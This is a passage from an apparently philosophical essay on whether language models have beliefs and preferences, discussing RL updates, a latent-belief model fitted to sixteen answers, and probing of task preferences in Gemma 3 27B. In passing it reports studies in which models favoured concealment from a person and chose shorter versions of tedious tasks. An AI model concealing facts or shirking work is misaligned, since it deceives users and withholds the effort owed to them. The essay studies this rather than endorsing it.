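Suppose output A has a probability of 73% and a reward of 0, while output B has a probability of 27% and a reward of 1. The average reward $\bar r$ is 0.27, so B's logit rises by 0.27 × 0.73 ≈ 0.20 units and A's falls by the same amount. If B had started at 0.1%, its logit would have risen by only about 0.001 units, because the model would rarely have sampled it. The probabilities a researcher reads therefore depend partly on what the model sampled during training.

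Reinforcement learning also weakens Keshet's claim that the training objective captures only statistical patterns in language. When a program checks answers to mathematics problems, the reward depends on whether an answer is correct, not on how often people write it. He could reply that the standard of correctness comes from the developers, so any meaning is still theirs. His conclusion doesn't depend on the claim about sampling, because a random draw doesn't become an act of commitment when training has rewarded earlier draws.

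Functionalists object that a state's causal role makes it mental, so a system with the right organisation has the right states. Keshet replies that matching inputs to outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists think a state has meaning if it plays the right role, so he is denying their theory more than refuting it. They also usually care about the system's internal organisation, which can't be established just by matching inputs to outputs.

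*Compatibilists* think an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it, as long as those causes respond to reasons. Keshet accepts this standard but says models fail it because statistical correlations govern what they do. Experiments can partly test this claim. In the study by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, models were more inclined to choose the shorter version of a task when the work was tedious. The models in Shkolnikov's study favoured concealment more when Amy didn't already know about the tip. The choices therefore change with facts that would be reasons for a person. Keshet also requires a model to recognise the reasons *as* reasons, and no study of choices alone could show that.

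The compatibilist standard helps identify which part of the process could count as choosing. If a new fact in the prompt raises the probability of A from 27% to 73%, the network has responded to that fact in computing the probabilities. The draw itself doesn't respond to anything, so for a single token, anything that resembles a choice must happen before it. Over many tokens, the network can also respond to earlier draws, for instance by retracting a step in its reasoning, so the whole run can respond to reasons even though no individual draw does.

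Even if Keshet is right about responsibility, it doesn't follow that models have no preferences. Most people wouldn't hold a cat responsible for stealing fish, but they would say it prefers fish to bread. To rule out preferences, he would need to show that preferences require states that have meaning for the system itself, and that language models can't have such states.

### A belief inferred from sixteen answers

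If preferences are inner states, they cause both the probabilities and the samples, and a researcher should look for that common cause. One way is to infer it from many different answers, as Smolin and Wilder did for belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, games in which one player is secretly a werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict.

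For every case, they put sixteen separate questions to the model at temperature 1. One question asked for a numerical probability, for example that the patient has the disease. Two asked for a rough level of likelihood, and thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number $z$, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all sixteen answers. For a decision $j$, they modelled the probability $P_j$ of a "yes" as

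$$\ln\frac{P_j}{1-P_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}.$$

The constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ depend only on the question, while $z$ changes from case to case. For example, if $\beta_j$ is 4 and $\alpha_j$ is 2.77, the model is equally likely to say yes or no when its belief is one third. At a belief of 40% it says yes 76% of the time, and at 25% it says yes 16% of the time.

Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the strongest models, the method also worked on areas and types of decision that they had left out when fitting it.

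They then tested the stated probability alone. In the best models, it recovered over 90% of the improvement over guessing achieved by a belief inferred from all the other answers. For example, if the inferred belief ranks 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability ranks 87%, the share recovered is (0.87 − 0.5)/(0.90 − 0.5), or about 93%. The result doesn't mean that the stated probabilities were 90% accurate about the patients or the werewolves.

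That stated probability is itself a single sample, but it carries much more information than a sampled "yes", which a model will often produce whether its belief is 55% or 95%. So whether one sample is good evidence depends on the question as well as on chance. The result also supports Wagner and Abend's advice to have models state probabilities in words, at least for capable models and questions of fact.

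Smolin and Wilder didn't use log-probabilities. Using log-probabilities would have removed some noise from the decisions, but it wouldn't have replaced $z$, because the sixteen prompts would still have had sixteen separate distributions, and connecting them would still have required a theory.

Preferences, as distinct from beliefs, enter this decision model through its constants. As in the medical decisions that Yamin and colleagues studied, the probability at which a language model switches its answer implies how it weighs one error against another. A model that switches at one third acts as if a missed case were twice as bad as a false alarm. In most of the decisions, Smolin and Wilder told the models how to weigh the errors, or which odds or threshold to use, so the switching points mainly showed how well the models followed instructions. The strongest model followed them most closely.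 Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to say yes to an equivalent decision that was worded differently.

They also asked whether a belief belongs to the model or to a particular conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five separate times, and then sampled several stated probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation within a case depended on which reasoning came first. If the stated probabilities for one case had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, for example, differences between the pieces of reasoning would account for about 7 points, and differences after the same reasoning for another 7. (The two combine as squares, so they don't add up to 14.)

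This fits Chalmers's view that we talk to something tied to a thread of conversation, not to the abstract model. On that view, the tokens sampled early in a conversation become part of the history of the thing that has the quasi-desires, as a person's past is part of theirs, so a researcher who averages over many conversations is surveying a population. But answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers given after another, so conversations with the same model also have a good deal in common.

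Smolin and Wilder don't claim that $z$ exists as a state inside the network, and they accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models believe anything. We also can't assume that the method would work as well for preferences. A hidden number for how much a model values an outcome should predict the model's choices, ratings and effort. Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that it wouldn't predict effort, at least.

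### A direction that tracks which tasks a model picks

The other way to find a common cause is to look inside the network, as *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* did. In similar experiments with Gemma 3 27B, described in a forum post, researchers had the model choose between pairs of tasks drawn from a set of 10,000 and used its choices to fit a score for each task. They then recorded the network's activity while it read a single task by itself, and trained a linear predictor to estimate the task's score from that activity.

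The predictor's estimates correlated at 0.86 with the scores of new tasks, and at 0.82 when the tasks came from a topic it hadn't seen in training. If a model prefers mathematics, there would be some correlation even if the network only represented "this is mathematics", so the researchers also tested a predictor trained on the base model's activity, which reached 0.63, and a program that only encoded the text of the tasks, which reached 0.35. A stronger text encoder, suggested by a reader, came close to the base model's figure. So the content of the tasks explains a lot of the result but apparently not all of it.

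The researchers also changed what the model favoured by telling it, for instance, that it loved or hated cheese. The predictor's scores for tasks about cheese then rose or fell along with the model's choices. On the tasks that such instructions targeted, the correlation between the two changes was 0.95. The predictor did badly when the model played a sadist, whose favourite tasks were ones the model normally avoids. The correlation there was −0.16, so a direction that tracks the ordinary assistant's choices doesn't track those of every character the model plays.

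To test whether the direction causes the model's choices to change, the researchers added it to the network's activity where the network was processing one task and subtracted it where the network was processing the other. Among pairs where the model had shown no clear preference, this moved the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points, while a random direction had almost no effect. Together with the larger effects in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences*, this is the best evidence so far that the probabilities and the samples have a common cause that researchers can locate.

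It is harder to show that the direction represents wanting. A reader of the forum post suggested that it might only mark text the model is about to write about. The researcher replied that the predictor scores each task alone, so it can't be picking up the winner of a comparison. But each task was still a request the model could carry out or refuse, and the model's least favourite topics included harmful requests. The direction could therefore represent how readily the model will comply, which in a person would differ from how much they want to.

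*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* criticises the practice of finding an internal state, checking it against a list of criteria and declaring it a belief or a desire. It recommends that researchers study behaviour first. The task experiments depend on behaviour too, because the predictor learned scores that came from sampled choices. If those choices had reflected a bias instead of a preference, the predictor would have learned the bias. Internal evidence of this kind can add to what researchers learn from samples and log-probabilities, but it can't easily overturn it.

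Evidence about a model's inner state could support mentalism if that state favoured a different option from the outputs. Suppose researchers told a model always to pick the task it liked less. The log-probabilities and the samples would both favour the disliked task, so neither would reveal the preference directly. If the internal direction still scored the other task higher, and that score predicted which task the model worked on longer once the instruction no longer applied, mentalists would have a strong case that the preference had been there throughout. If the direction followed the instruction instead, it would be a step in producing the choice, and we would have no more reason to call it the preference than to call the logits the preference.
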